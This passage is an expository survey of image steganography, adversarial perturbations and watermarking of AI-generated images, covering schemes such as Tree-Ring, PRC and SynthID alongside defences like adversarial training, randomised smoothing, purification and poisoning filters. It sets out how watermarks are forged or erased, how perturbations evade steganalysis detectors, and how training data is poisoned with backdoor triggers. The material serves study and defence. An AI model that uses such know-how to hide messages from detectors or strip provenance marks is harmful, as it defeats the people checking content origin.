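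Encrypting the secret picture first doesn't work as a defence with a network of this kind, because an encrypted picture looks like random noise. When Zhang and colleagues tried to hide noise, the average error was about 49 levels. Decoders with random weights may be a better defence. In the 2024 method that subtracts a generated cover, several such decoders each extracted a different picture from one perturbation, so they can't all read the same code. Liu and colleagues did not test decoders of this type.

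### Cooperation and capacity

An attack and a message usually differ most in how M was trained. A classifier's owner trains it to label photographs and perhaps to resist perturbations, while a hiding network's decoder is trained on the patterns it will have to read. A universal attack that changed values by up to 10 levels conveyed a single chosen label about three times in four. A trained decoder recovered an entire picture from changes averaging 2.4 levels.

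There are exceptions on both sides. The random decoders in fixed-network steganography are untrained, and the sender must search for δ just as an attacker does. A classifier with a backdoor has learned to respond to a hidden signal, although its owner doesn't know it. Tanay and colleagues wrote such a response directly into a network's weights instead of training it in.

The outputs also differ in size. A label chosen from a thousand holds about 10 bits, while a message output by a fixed network can hold almost 200,000.

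### Hiding from people and hiding from statistics

An attacker who keeps within a perturbation budget is hiding, at most, from people. A sender who wants to keep the very existence of a message secret also has to satisfy

|A(x + δ) − A(x)| < a very small number,

where A is the score that a steganalysis program gives a picture. A small δ doesn't guarantee this, as the weakness of least-significant-bit hiding shows.

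In *Detecting Adversarial Examples* (2018), Schöttle, Schlögl and colleagues applied one of the oldest steganalysis methods to adversarial perturbations. The method estimates each pixel from its eight neighbours by adding half the value of each of the four at the sides and subtracting a quarter of the value of each of the four at the corners. If all eight are 100, the estimate is 200 − 100 = 100, and a pixel that an attacker has raised to 108 differs from its estimate by 8. The method marks the picture as suspicious if the weighted average of these differences is high.

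On handwritten digits, the filter caught 53% of PGD perturbations with a budget of 0.1, 98% at 0.15 and all of them at 0.2 and above, with no false alarms. However, PGD was not set up to evade the filter, and digits on a blank background are close to the easiest case. Perturbations against a network trained to resist attack were smoother, and the filter caught only 5% of them at a budget of 0.3.

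Networks that hide whole pictures often fail this stricter test as well. *A Brief Survey on Deep Learning Based Data Hiding* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2021) collected results for SRNet, a network that detects hidden data. SRNet's accuracy was 99.6% against Baluja's method and 75% to 77% against three later ones, where guessing would score 50%. Its reported accuracy against HiNet was 55.9%, which would make HiNet's stego images nearly indistinguishable from ordinary photographs.

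Later work is less encouraging for senders. In *On the Possible Detectability of Image-in-Image Steganography*, Mallet (2026) detected the output of several popular methods of this kind with over 99% accuracy, using hand-designed statistics that predate most of the methods. Even a much simpler test based on eight numbers per picture reached 84.6%. A sender can train the encoder against a detector, but Zhang, Lin and colleagues point out that this doesn't guarantee it will get past a detector someone else has trained separately.

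## Hidden marks and messages in generated images

Unlike the sender of a secret message, a company that watermarks its AI-generated pictures can say so openly, and several do. The watermark needs to be invisible only to avoid spoiling the picture. It must also survive cropping, compression and other changes people make to pictures online, so that a detector can later check where a picture came from. A label stored in the file alongside the picture would be simpler, but software often strips such labels by accident.

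### Three places for a mark

Data can be hidden in three places when an image is generated: the finished pixels, the generator's weights, and the random noise a diffusion model starts from.

An encoder network can add a mark to the pixels of a finished image, and a decoder network can read it, as in systems that hide messages. This process doesn't involve the generator, so the same two networks can be used on images from any generator.

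Stable Signature, published by Fernandez and colleagues in 2023, builds the watermark into the image generator's weights. The method retrains the last network in Stable Diffusion, which expands the compressed picture into pixels, until a watermark reader finds the same string of bits in every picture it produces. To test a picture, the reader counts the matching bits. If the string has 48 bits and an unmarked picture matches each one half the time, 41 or more will match by chance in fewer than one unmarked picture in a million. At a false alarm rate that low, the reader still recognised over 90% of marked pictures cropped to a tenth of their area.

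However, Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025) warn in *SynthID-Image* that the bits read from unmarked pictures don't behave like fair coin flips. They therefore measure the false alarm rate on large collections of pictures instead of calculating it.

A generator's developer can also poison its training data so that it learns to add a mark to its images. *Tree-Ring Watermarks* (Wen, Kirchenbauer and colleagues, 2023) describes earlier work that did this by marking every training picture.

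### Writing a key into the starting noise

Wen and colleagues' Tree-Ring method changes the noise from which a picture is generated, without changing the model's weights or adding anything to the finished picture. For a picture of 512 by 512 pixels, Stable Diffusion starts from 4 × 64 × 64 = 16,384 random numbers and removes noise from them in many steps. DDIM, a common procedure for these steps, adds no further randomness, so the starting noise and the prompt together determine the picture.

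At every stage the array is a mixture, x = a · picture + b · noise, and the share of noise falls from step to step. The network predicts the noise, e. The program then works out the picture this implies and mixes it again with less noise:

picture = (x − b·e)/a, x_next = a_next · picture + b_next · e.

For example, suppose a single number x is 1, with a = 0.6 and b = 0.8 at the current step and a = 0.8 and b = 0.6 at the next. If the network predicts e = 0.5, the implied picture value is (1 − 0.8 × 0.5)/0.6 = 1, and the next value of x is 0.8 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 1.1.

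A detector runs the steps backwards, from 1.1 to 1. It would need the network's prediction at x = 1, which it doesn't have, so it uses the prediction at 1.1 instead. If that is also 0.5, the detector gets back exactly 1. If it is 0.52, the detector gets 1.007. Wen and colleagues found that these errors stay small enough to recover the starting noise approximately, even without the prompt.

The whole scheme has four steps:

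1. **Encode the key.** Draw random noise and take its Fourier transform. Overwrite a small disc around the broadest waves with the key, a set of concentric rings that each have one random value. Then transform back.
2. **Generate.** Run the diffusion model on this noise in the usual way.
3. **Invert.** Given a picture to check, run the steps backwards to estimate its starting noise.
4. **Test for the key.** Take the Fourier transform of the estimate and compute η = (1/σ²) · Σ |kᵢ − yᵢ|², where k is the key, y the recovered values in the disc and σ² their average squared size.

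A small η means the recovered values lie close to the key. Inverting an ordinary photograph gives values that look like Gaussian noise, so a standard formula gives the probability of getting an η this small by chance. The detector reports a mark if that probability is below a chosen limit.

The rings help against rotation because rotating an image rotates its Fourier transform by the same angle, and a ring looks the same after rotation. Wen and colleagues found it curious that the rings still help when someone rotates the finished image, since they are in the noise.

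A later reproduction, *Invisible Watermarks* (2024), casts doubt on how dependable this is. It matched the original results on unedited pictures, detecting 99.6% of marks with 1% false alarms. For edited pictures, it measured the probability that a marked picture gets a better score than an unmarked one, which would be 0.5 by guessing. This probability was 0.965 after blurring, compared with 0.999 in the original work, and 0.463 after rotation, compared with 0.935. The paper's explanation is that detection depends heavily on recovering noise very similar to the original.

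### Marks that nobody can detect without the key

Tree-Ring's key also makes the starting noise slightly abnormal. Gunn, Zhao and Song (2024), in *An Undetectable Watermark for Generative Image Models*, found that this lowers the quality and variety of the pictures. They found a subtler problem in Gaussian Shading, a scheme whose key fixes the sign of each starting number. A single picture made this way doesn't reveal the watermark, because every pattern of signs is equally likely in ordinary noise. But all pictures made with the same key start from noise with the same signs, whereas two independent draws would agree on about half. As a result, pictures for the same prompt look noticeably more alike.

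The remedy is a fresh pattern of signs for each picture that only the key holder can recognise. *Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes* (2024) introduced suitable codes and proposed using their codewords in place of a generator's randomness. In Gunn and colleagues' version, called the PRC watermark, each starting number is

zᵢ = cᵢ · |yᵢ|,

where y is ordinary Gaussian noise and c is a codeword made of +1s and −1s.

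The key is a secret list of small groups of positions. In a codeword, the signs in each group usually multiply to +1, while in random noise they do so half the time. The detector inverts the picture, takes the signs and counts the groups that multiply to +1. Suppose that each group has three positions, that every group in the codeword multiplies to +1, and that inversion gets each sign right 90% of the time. Then about 756 of 1,000 groups would multiply to +1 in a marked picture, compared with 500, give or take 16, in an unmarked one.

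The share falls to 60.5% with groups of seven, so errors in the recovered signs do more damage. But an outsider has far more possible groups to consider, because 16,384 positions can form about 6 × 10²⁵ groups of seven, compared with about 7 × 10¹¹ groups of three.

A watermark is undetectable if no efficient program without the key can tell whether a generator uses it, even after requesting many pictures with prompts of its choice. More exactly, for any such program A, the difference

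| P(A reports a mark, given a marking generator) − P(A reports a mark, given an ordinary one) |

must shrink faster than any fixed power of 1/n as the size n of the noise array grows. The proof for the PRC watermark is short. Suppose a program could tell marked pictures from unmarked ones. Anyone could then feed a string of signs into the generator, run the program on the result, and so tell codewords from random strings. The code is designed to make that infeasible.

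This last claim is conditional because the known codes rely on a problem called learning parity with noise being very hard, according to *Attribute-based Undetectable Watermarking for Generative AI Models* (2026). The task is to solve a system of equations in zeros and ones when some of the given answers are wrong, and it would be easy if all the answers were correct.

An undetectable mark can't lower quality by any measure that a computer can calculate efficiently, since a drop in quality would reveal it. A mark added to finished pixels can't meet the definition of undetectability without extra assumptions, because anyone who has the original can compare the two. In Gunn and colleagues' experiments, an image classifier quickly learned to recognise marks from every other scheme they tested, but not from theirs. However, they chose parameters outside the range that the proof covers, and they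 advise against relying on the scheme where undetectability is critical.

### Messages without an original

*Ideal Pseudorandom Codes* (2024) points out that undetectability is the same property as secrecy in steganography, so an undetectable watermark that holds many bits can also carry secret messages. The PRC watermark can carry 512 bits that survive a lot of editing, or at least 2,500 if the image is not altered. In a 512-by-512-pixel image, 2,500 bits is about 0.01 bits per pixel, or about 1/300 of what can be hidden using a fixed decoder or the lowest bits of the pixel values.

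The sender gets something for this loss of space. A message hidden in an existing photograph is at risk if the photograph turns up elsewhere, because a comparison may expose the changes. When the message determines the noise, the stego image is the only version there has ever been. (Methods that hide data in a recreatable generated cover still alter that cover.)

Cai, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *No Prompt, No Leaks*, use the starting noise to send a whole picture. A network converts the secret picture into the starting array, and the receiver inverts the diffusion steps and then the network. To be reversible, the network splits its input into two halves and changes one at a time. Suppose the halves are 3 and 2. The network computes a number from the 2, say 1, and adds it to the 3, giving 4. It then computes a factor and a shift from the 4, say 1.5 and 0.5, and turns the 2 into 2 × 1.5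 + 0.5 = 3.5. The receiver has 4 and 3.5, computes the same factor and shift from the 4, and gets back (3.5 − 0.5)/1.5 = 2. It then computes the 1 from the 2 and subtracts it from the 4 to get 3. The computations that produce the 1, the factor and the shift can be as complicated as the designers like, because the receiver repeats them and never has to reverse them.

Many earlier methods of this kind needed the receiver to have the right text prompt, and a slight change to the prompt could ruin the recovery. In some earlier methods, parts of the secret picture showed in the stego image. Cai and colleagues steer the generator with features from reference pictures instead of a prompt, and invert without any guidance. After each backward step, their program runs a forward step and uses the mismatch to correct the result. But reversibility doesn't guarantee that the starting array looks like random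 noise, so this method, unlike the PRC watermark, has no proof of secrecy.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Style as Cover*, deal with leaked originals differently. They hide a secret picture in a photograph, then repaint the result in the style of a public artwork, so comparing it with the original photograph reveals little. The style network works on lists of internal numbers called channels. In each channel it subtracts the average, divides by the spread, and applies the artwork's average and spread, so the values 1, 2, 3 and 10, 20, 30 give identical results. This would erase a secret stored in a channel's overall level or contrast, so the secret has to be in the pattern that remains. Two detection networks recognised the repainted stego images about 51% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. The detectors had only a few training examples and might do better with more.

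Compression is a problem for any message in the noise, because the receiver has to reconstruct the noise from a damaged picture. To reduce the error, Gunn and colleagues use gradient descent to search for a compressed array that the generator's last network turns into the received picture. An attack whose target is a whole image uses the same kind of search. *Robust Provably Secure Image Steganography via Latent Iterative Optimization* also optimises in the compressed space. On pictures from Stable Diffusion 2.1, this improved recovery across file formats, but the receiver still extracted a noticeably smaller share of the message correctly from JPEGs at quality 50 than from uncompressed files.

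### SynthID-Image

The most widely used system, SynthID, adds its mark to the pixels of the finished image. Google DeepMind announced it in August 2023, and Gowal and colleagues described the image version in 2025. They marked the pixels because they wanted one detector for all of Google's present and future generators, and a mark in the noise or weights depends on a particular model. They also wanted detection to be fast, since they expect detectors to run far more often than generators, and inverting a diffusion model for every check would take a lot of computation.

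An encoder f adds the mark to a picture x, and a decoder g reads it. For a string of bits c, the payload, training looks for the networks that

- minimise E[ loss( g(T(f(x, c))), c ) ],
- subject to d(x, f(x)) ≤ ε,

where T is a random edit, such as a crop or a change of brightness, and d is the visible difference. The average over random edits works like Athalye and colleagues' average over random views. SynthID treats the question of whether there is a mark separately from reading the payload. SynthID-O, a version for partner companies, stores 136 bits in 512 by 512 pixels.

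During development, team members compared marked and unmarked versions side by side and tried to pick the marked one. The team aimed for a success rate within ten percentage points of 50%, even though its members knew what the marks tended to look like. In a more realistic test, outside raters each saw one version of a generated picture and looked for flaws, and the researchers compared how often they found flaws with and without the mark. SynthID-O added the fewest visible flaws of the methods tested. Two other methods scored well on computed measures such as PSNR but badly with the raters. Nearly uniform pictures, pixel art and black-and-white images are especially hard to mark invisibly, and a provider may choose to leave some of them unmarked.

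To test robustness, Gowal and colleagues marked 10,000 photographs and applied 30 kinds of edit. The table gives the share of marks detected, with thresholds set for an average of 0.1% false alarms under the strongest edits. WAM and VideoSeal are open systems from Meta. StegaStamp's design has also been used to hide backdoor triggers.

| System | Payload | Edits of random strength | Strongest edits | Strongest combinations of edits |
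|---|---|---|---|---|
| SynthID-O | 136 bits | 99.98% | 99.72% | 98.06% |
| WAM | 32 bits | 90.62% | 83.37% | 55.96% |
| VideoSeal 1.0 | 256 bits | 89% | 77% | 31% |
| StegaStamp | 100 bits | 72% | 67% | 27% |

StegaStamp survived noise and compression almost perfectly but did badly after rotations and other geometric changes. For SynthID-O, reading the payload was harder than detecting the mark. Under the strongest combinations of edits, its decoder read 89.5% of the bits correctly, so about 14 of the 136 were wrong before any error correction. The developer ran these tests itself, and they covered everyday edits rather than deliberate attacks.

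The system had marked over ten billion images and video frames according to the 2025 paper, and more than 100 billion images and videos by May 2026 according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI, Nvidia, Eleven Labs, And More To Adopt Google's SynthID Watermarking Technology* (2026). In October, Kohli's *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally* (2026) announced a public website for checking files. Nairametrics' *Google Opens AI content detection tool to users worldwide* (2026) gives a total of 180 billion by then and names OpenAI, NVIDIA and Kakao as partners, with Apple to follow. Google's other products already handled over a million checks a day.

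At that volume even rare mistakes add up. With 0.1% false alarms, a million checks of unmarked pictures would produce 1,000 wrong results a day. Gowal and colleagues describe a way to control this without assumptions about how the scores behave. The detector compares a picture's score with those of n pictures known to be unmarked and computes

p = (1 + number of them that score at least as high)/(n + 1).

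If 4 of 9,999 unmarked pictures score at least as high as the picture being tested, the p-value is 0.0005. A second comparison uses pictures known to carry the mark, and the detector can report unclear cases as inconclusive.

A negative result from SynthID Detector proves little about whether an image is AI-generated because, as International Business Times' *Google Launches SynthID Detector Worldwide* notes, many generators don't use SynthID. The article adds that a positive result doesn't distinguish a wholly generated picture from a real photograph edited with AI.

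### Forging and erasing

The attacks on classifiers also apply to watermark readers. Someone who wants to pass off a real photograph as generated, or blame a picture on a certain company, needs the reader to output a particular payload c*:

minimise over δ: loss( g(x + δ), c* ), with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

Forging a mark requires a targeted perturbation that makes the decoder output 136 chosen bits rather than one chosen label. To erase a mark, any output other than the true payload may be enough, so the attacker raises the loss for the true payload, as in an untargeted attack. If the decoder only reports whether a mark is present, forging and erasing differ only in whether the attacker starts with an unmarked or a marked image.

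When a mark is added to an image's finished pixels, there is always an invisible change that would remove it and another that would forge it on an unmarked image. The encoder may alter a picture only by an amount that people can't see, so the unmarked original and the marked version differ by no more than that amount. Designers can only make these changes hard to find.

How hard a mark is to erase depends on the attacker's access. Gowal and colleagues concede that erasing is particularly easy if the decoder's weights are public, and that training a decoder to withstand the worst possible change remains largely unsolved. SynthID's weights are private, and the researchers say they aim to make attacks without the weights too expensive to carry out on a large scale.

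An attacker without the weights can train a surrogate network, as Quiring and colleagues did against Broken Arrows. Gunn and colleagues report that this kind of attack also removes the Tree-Ring watermark with minimal loss of image quality, because a network easily learns its pattern. A surrogate should be unable to learn an undetectable watermark. Gunn and colleagues tried ten kinds of removal attack on their PRC watermark, and none removed it without significantly degrading the image. PRC was the most robust of the three schemes that harmed image quality least.

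An undetectable watermark may still be possible to erase. The PRC watermark is known to be in the signs of the starting noise, even if nobody can read it, and numbers close to zero change sign easily. *Removal Attack and Defense on AI-generated Content Latent-based Watermarking* (2025) presents an attack on marks in the noise and a defence.

Forging a mark can require even less. If a scheme shifts all its pictures in a similar way, the average of many marked pictures differs from the average of many unmarked ones by roughly that shift. *Hidden in the Noise* (2024) reports that forging a mark this way works even when the marked and unmarked pictures are unrelated, while erasing one typically requires marked and unmarked versions of the same pictures. Tree-Ring is among the schemes at risk.

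To make forgery harder, Gowal and colleagues train the encoder to make each mark depend on its picture, so that a pattern taken from one picture is unlikely to work on another. A provider can also keep a compact description of every picture it generates and accept a mark only if the picture matches one of these descriptions. A forged mark on a real photograph would then be rejected. Storage needs and false matches grow with the collection, so the provider eventually has to delete old entries. Gunn and colleagues say that their scheme would be provably resistant to forgery if combined with a method for unforgeable attribution from the work that introduced the codes.

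A public detector gives attackers yes-or-no answers, which were enough for some older attacks on watermarks. A provider can limit queries and retrain the decoder when someone finds a new attack. Replacing the encoder is harder, because the decoder must still recognise the old mark in billions of published pictures.

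## Detecting, removing and resisting perturbations

A faint change to a picture can make a network produce an output the attacker chose, or it can hide a sender's message, but a defence against one may do nothing about the other. Defenders can retrain the network, clean the picture before the network receives it, look for statistical traces of a change, or remove altered examples from the training data.

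### Training on attacked pictures

The most successful defence against attacks is adversarial training. Mądry and colleagues wrote it in 2017 as one optimisation problem inside another:

minimise over θ: E[ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of J(θ, x + δ, y) ].

The inner problem is an untargeted attack, and the outer problem is ordinary training on the attacked pictures. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly, so the training program approximates it with a few steps of PGD on each picture. It has to repeat the attack each time a picture comes up again, because the weights have changed. Training against untargeted attacks also covers targeted ones, since a network that gives the right label after every permitted change can't give the attacker's label.

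Each PGD step takes about as much computation as an ordinary training step. *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers* (2022) used five steps per picture on ImageNet, so it needed about six gradient computations for every one in ordinary training. It stopped after 10 passes through the data to save time. The best results also take a lot of data. In a copy of the RobustBench leaderboard that Nicholas Carlini used in a test question, the top two CIFAR-10 networks had trained on an extra 50 million synthetic pictures, a thousand times as many as in the original training set.

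RobustBench tests networks with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning. *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022) calls AutoAttack the de facto standard. Clean accuracy is the share of pictures a network labels correctly when they are unaltered, and robust accuracy is the share it labels correctly under attack. The table's first three rows come from an early version of the leaderboard in RobustBench's *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness*, and the last two come from Bunzel's *VanillaBench* (2026).

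| Network | Pictures and budget | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | CIFAR-10, 8 levels | 94.8% | 0.0% |
| Mądry and colleagues | CIFAR-10, 8 levels | 87.1% | 44.0% |
| Best in late 2020 | CIFAR-10, 8 levels | 91.1% | 65.9% |
| Best in July 2026 | CIFAR-10, 8 levels | 93.6% | 75.3% |
| Best in July 2026 | ImageNet, 4 levels | 78.8% | 62.1% |

In July 2026, the newest network on the leaderboard dated from 2024. The best ordinary networks reach 99.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 91.0% on ImageNet, so the two record holders are 5.9 and 12.2 percentage points less accurate on clean images. Some of this gap comes from differences in design. Across all the networks on the leaderboard, the average gap to the best ordinary network was 12.0 points on CIFAR-10 and 17.9 on ImageNet, but it fell to 7.6 and 8.5 points when Bunzel compared each network with an ordinary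 one of the same or a similar design.

Making a classifier more resistant to attack doesn't always make it less accurate. Bonnet, Furon and Bas (2020), in *Adversarial Images through Stega Glasses*, tested a version of the classifier EfficientNet whose developers had used adversarial examples in training to make it more accurate. It classified 84.3% of clean pictures correctly, compared with 82.8% for the ordinary version, and PGD fooled it 71.8% of the time instead of 88.0%. But it is still easy to fool, and the networks with much higher resistance have all lost accuracy on clean pictures.

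Resistance also falls quickly as the budget grows. In *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), a small CIFAR-10 network trained with ten-step PGD had a robust accuracy of 47.0% at 8 levels, 33.3% at 12, 22.3% at 16 and 11.5% at 32. A network that gave every picture the same label would get 10%. *Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench under three norms and found failures that the usual L∞ test misses.

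None of this helps against hidden messages. The sender and receiver choose the decoder themselves, and they want it to respond to faint patterns.

### A guarantee from random noise

Robust accuracy measures resistance only to the attacks tested. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) reports eleven ImageNet networks whose accuracy was 2.3 to 6.0 percentage points lower under AutoAttack than under 100-step PGD. A stronger attack might lower it further.

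Randomised smoothing instead guarantees that no change below a certain size can alter the answer. The program makes many copies of the picture, adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each, classifies them all and answers with the most common label. Let p_A be the probability of that label under the noise and p_B the probability of the runner-up. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that the answer stays the same for every perturbation with an L2 norm below

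R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, Φ⁻¹(p_A) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(p_B) is −1.28, so R = 0.64.

The formula is easiest to understand for a flat boundary between two labels. If 10% of the noisy copies land on the wrong side, the picture is 1.28σ = 0.64 from the boundary, and an attacker has to move it that far to make the wrong label as common as the right one. The proof shows that the attacker can't succeed with a smaller change against a boundary of any other shape with the same two probabilities.

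A norm of 0.64 spread evenly over a 224-by-224 picture is a change of 0.4 levels per colour value. That is small, but the PGD perturbations that fooled the ordinary EfficientNet were smaller on average, with a norm of 0.33. The guarantee is still far from covering the L∞ budgets on the leaderboard, since changing every value by 4 levels gives a norm of 6.1. Adding more noise increases the radius but makes the pictures harder to classify. The method needs thousands of noisy copies to estimate p_A reliably, and because p_A is estimated, the guarantee holds only with a chosen level of confidence, such as 99.9%.

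RobustBench excludes most defences that use randomness, because they often only mask the gradient. It makes an exception for provable guarantees such as this one, according to its documentation, reproduced by Ecosyste.ms. The guarantee applies to a classifier's answer, so it doesn't help anyone find or remove a hidden message.

### Cleaning the picture

Compression and denoising can disrupt both adversarial perturbations and hidden messages without retraining the targeted network. JPEG compression removes fine detail by rounding. A denoising network replaces each small area with its prediction of the clean picture. Diffusion-based purification adds random noise to the picture, then uses a diffusion model to remove the noise and regenerate the fine detail.

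The added noise makes the perturbation hard to distinguish from the rest of the noise, and the diffusion model then redraws the area according to what natural pictures usually look like. The noise doesn't cancel the perturbation by itself. In the earlier linear classifier with 150,528 weights of 0.01 or −0.01, a signed step of 8 levels shifts the total by 47, while random noise with a standard deviation of 30 levels typically shifts it by about 0.5.

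Hidden data is easy to destroy in this way if the sender hasn't prepared for it. JPEG compression erased the code that CycleGAN hid in fine detail. Far more information also has to survive in a message than in an attack on a classifier, which only has to produce one wrong label. If cleaning flips 10% of the bits in a 196,608-bit message, almost 20,000 are wrong and an encrypted file is lost.

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Stego Battlefield*, tested whether pictures hidden by DeepMIH, a network that hides one picture inside another, survive being posted on real websites. They uploaded ten stego images to each of three social networks and then downloaded them. The hidden pictures survived on X and Instagram, which did not compress these uploads further. Facebook did compress them further, and none of the hidden pictures could be recovered. But a sender can compare the uploaded and downloaded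 files, work out how the site processes pictures, and train the hiding network to survive that processing. Sun and colleagues therefore suggest that sites vary their compression at random. A site that cleans every upload may also erase watermarks that its operators want to read.

An attacker can prepare for cleaning as well. If c is the cleaning step, the attack becomes

minimise over δ: J(θ, c(x + δ), t), with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε.

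If the cleaning step has no usable gradient, the attacker can ignore it when computing the gradient, as in the attack adapted to printers and cameras. This works because the cleaned picture is close to the original. If the cleaning is random, the attacker averages the gradient over several runs.

In 2018, Guo and colleagues published a defence that compressed pictures, smoothed them, or rebuilt them from small patches of clean photographs. It stopped many ordinary attacks. Later that year, in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner designed an attack that accounted for these steps and reduced the classifier's accuracy to 0%.

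Diffusion-based purification is harder to attack because the gradient must pass through many random steps. DiffPure, a 2022 method, had high robust accuracy in early tests, but its accuracy was considerably lower under later attacks that computed the gradient more faithfully and averaged it over more random draws.

In an adaptive evaluation, the attacker knows the defence and designs the attack around it. Some defences fail even against attacks that are not tailored to them. The early version of RobustBench's leaderboard lists four published defences with clean accuracies of 89% to 94% whose robust accuracy under AutoAttack was between 0.00% and 1.35%. AutoAttack is the same for every network, so it can miss weaknesses. RobustBench therefore also accepts results from adaptive attacks and records the lowest accuracy anyone has found.

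### Looking for traces

Steganalysis can also detect adversarial perturbations, as Schöttle and colleagues' filter did for handwritten digits. Bonnet and colleagues applied it to ImageNet photographs using the detection network SRNet. They trained the network on 15,651 photographs, each paired with a version altered by a one-step attack.

At a 5% false alarm rate, SRNet detected 93.5% of new one-step perturbations. It also detected 93.3% of PGD perturbations and 94.5% of those from Carlini and Wagner's attack, although these were only about a third as large and SRNet had never trained on them. PGD fooled the ordinary EfficientNet 88.0% of the time, but it both fooled the classifier and evaded SRNet only 5.9% of the time.

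The researchers then took the attacker's side. An attack usually produces fractional changes, while an image file stores whole levels, so the attacker has to round anyway. They used this freedom to choose a whole number ℓᵢ for each colour value that

minimises Σᵢ ( ℓᵢ²/σᵢ² − λgᵢℓᵢ ).

Here σᵢ² measures how much the picture naturally varies around that value, and gᵢ is how much raising the value by one level helps the attack. The program looks for the smallest λ that keeps the wrong label. The best change before rounding is λgᵢσᵢ²/2. If λgᵢ is 1, a value in a smooth sky with σᵢ² = 0.5 should change by 0.25, which rounds to zero, while one in grass with σᵢ² = 4 should change by 2 levels. The perturbation therefore concentrates in textured areas, where it is harder to detect by steganalysis.

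GINA, a rule borrowed from steganography, also favours changing neighbouring values in the same direction. When the attack used GINA and could choose from four whole numbers for each value, SRNet's detection rate fell from 93.3% to 20.7%, and the attack fooled both networks 69.9% of the time. The root-mean-square change rose from 0.2 levels to 0.6, still far too small to see. Bonnet and colleagues concluded that steganography helps the attacker more than the defender, but they did not retrain SRNet on the new perturbations.

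In a related experiment, Ma, Guan and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Spatial Steganography Based on Probability-Controlled Adversarial Examples*, used adversarial gradients to protect hidden messages from detection. A sender can flip a value's lowest bit by raising or lowering the value by one level. The researchers chose whichever direction made a detection network more likely to classify the picture as clean. Existing detectors then did no better than guessing, but a detector trained on these pictures found them more easily than pictures with messages hidden by ordinary methods.

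Pushing the network to classify an image as "clean" with full confidence added a pattern of its own, so Ma and colleagues aimed for a probability of 50%. In a test on 100 pictures, aiming for full confidence raised a statistical measure of the distance between stego and clean images by 30% compared with ordinary hiding, while aiming for 50% lowered it by 60%. The 50% target also made hidden messages harder to find for detectors trained on that method. The researchers also had to remove a checkerboard pattern that the gradient produced in smooth areas, because it was another clue that an image held hidden data.

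A defender can retrain a detector only on hiding methods for which examples exist. Sun and colleagues tested eight detectors on twelve methods of hiding pictures or text in images. The best two detectors had an average F1 score above 0.99 for hidden pictures on one collection of photographs when they had been trained on the hiding method used. They detected even the output of DeepMIH, whose changes are practically invisible, with a PSNR of 44 dB.

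Scores often fell sharply when detectors were tested on hiding methods they had not been trained on. StegNet, a detector trained on one hiding network, scored 0.98 on that network's output, 0.06 on DeepMIH and 0.01 on Baluja's method. Half of the test pictures were stego images, so a score of 0.01 means that StegNet missed about 99% of them. Another detector, trained on HiDDeN, scored 0.98 on HiDDeN and 0.00 on SteganoGAN. Some detectors did better, including one trained on a diffusion-based method that scored between 0.74 and 0.88 on four others, probably because the five methods leave similar traces.

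Performance also dropped on unfamiliar photographs, even when the hiding method stayed the same. StegNet's score for Baluja's method fell from 0.99 to 0.03 when the researchers changed the collection of cover images.

The main obstacle for defenders is a lack of examples of what senders actually use, not computing power. Training a detector took at most half an hour, and most detectors checked a picture in about 1.5 milliseconds, whereas most of the networks for hiding pictures took between 13 and 57 hours to train. False alarms are also a problem on a large site, since the 5% rate in Bonnet and colleagues' tests would wrongly flag 50,000 of every million innocent pictures.

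### Cleaning and certifying training data

People are poor at spotting clean-label poisoning. Han and colleagues cite a study in which 48 professional annotators missed more than 86% of poisoned pictures with correct labels. Their own defence, SAGE, compares every training picture with a small set that an expert has verified. For CIFAR-10 the set had 22 pictures: two clean ones from each of the ten classes and two confirmed poisons.

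A network trained on a separate dataset turns each picture into a list of features, and SAGE computes

score = Σⱼ gⱼ · exp(τ · simⱼ) / Σⱼ exp(τ · simⱼ).

Here simⱼ is the cosine similarity to the j-th verified picture, gⱼ is 1 for a poison and 0 for a clean picture, and τ sets how strongly the closest matches dominate. SAGE discards a picture if its score is at least 0.5. Suppose τ is 13 and a picture has a similarity of 0.9 to both poisons and 0.6 to all the clean pictures. Each poison then counts 49 times as much as a clean picture, and the score is 0.83. If the similarity to the clean pictures is 0.8 instead, the score is 0.27.

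In tests with 500 poisons among 50,000 pictures, SAGE found at least 480 on average and discarded fewer than 1,000 pictures in total. The success rates of feature collision and Bullseye Polytope fell to zero, and that of gradient matching fell from 75–100% to at most 5%. An earlier defence, EPIC, limited gradient matching to a 5–10% success rate but discarded about 40% of the data.

SAGE did less well elsewhere. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, it found only half of the poisons, but that still cut Bullseye Polytope's success rate from 30% to 10%. It cut the success rate of one clean-label backdoor from 91% to 13%, but that of another only from 94% to 46%. In the gradient-matching tests, the network trained on the cleaned data was also about five percentage points less accurate on ordinary pictures.

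SAGE needs confirmed poisons to start with, and these are hard to find if professional annotators miss most of them. It also needs clean examples from every class. When the researchers picked the clean examples at random, SAGE discarded 1,500 to 2,200 clean pictures instead of about 200. They did not test SAGE against an attacker who knows about it. Such an attacker could make the poisons less similar to one another, though this might weaken the attack.

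Certification aims to rule out every attack within a given limit, including unknown ones. Sosnin and colleagues can do this for very small models by applying an exact solver to a whole training run. The solver tracks the most damaging attack found so far and a proven upper bound on the damage any attack could do. When that attack's damage equals the bound, the answer is exact. If time runs out first, the bound is still valid. In their experiments, older certification methods could guarantee only 0% accuracy.

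Exact certification is still far from feasible for an image classifier with millions of weights. The models had at most ten inputs, the largest training set had 320 examples, and none of the data were images. There are 75 million ways to flip five labels out of 100 and 17 trillion ways to flip ten, which helps explain why the exact results stopped at five. Each certificate also assumes particular starting weights and a particular order of the training data.

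### Protecting vision-language models

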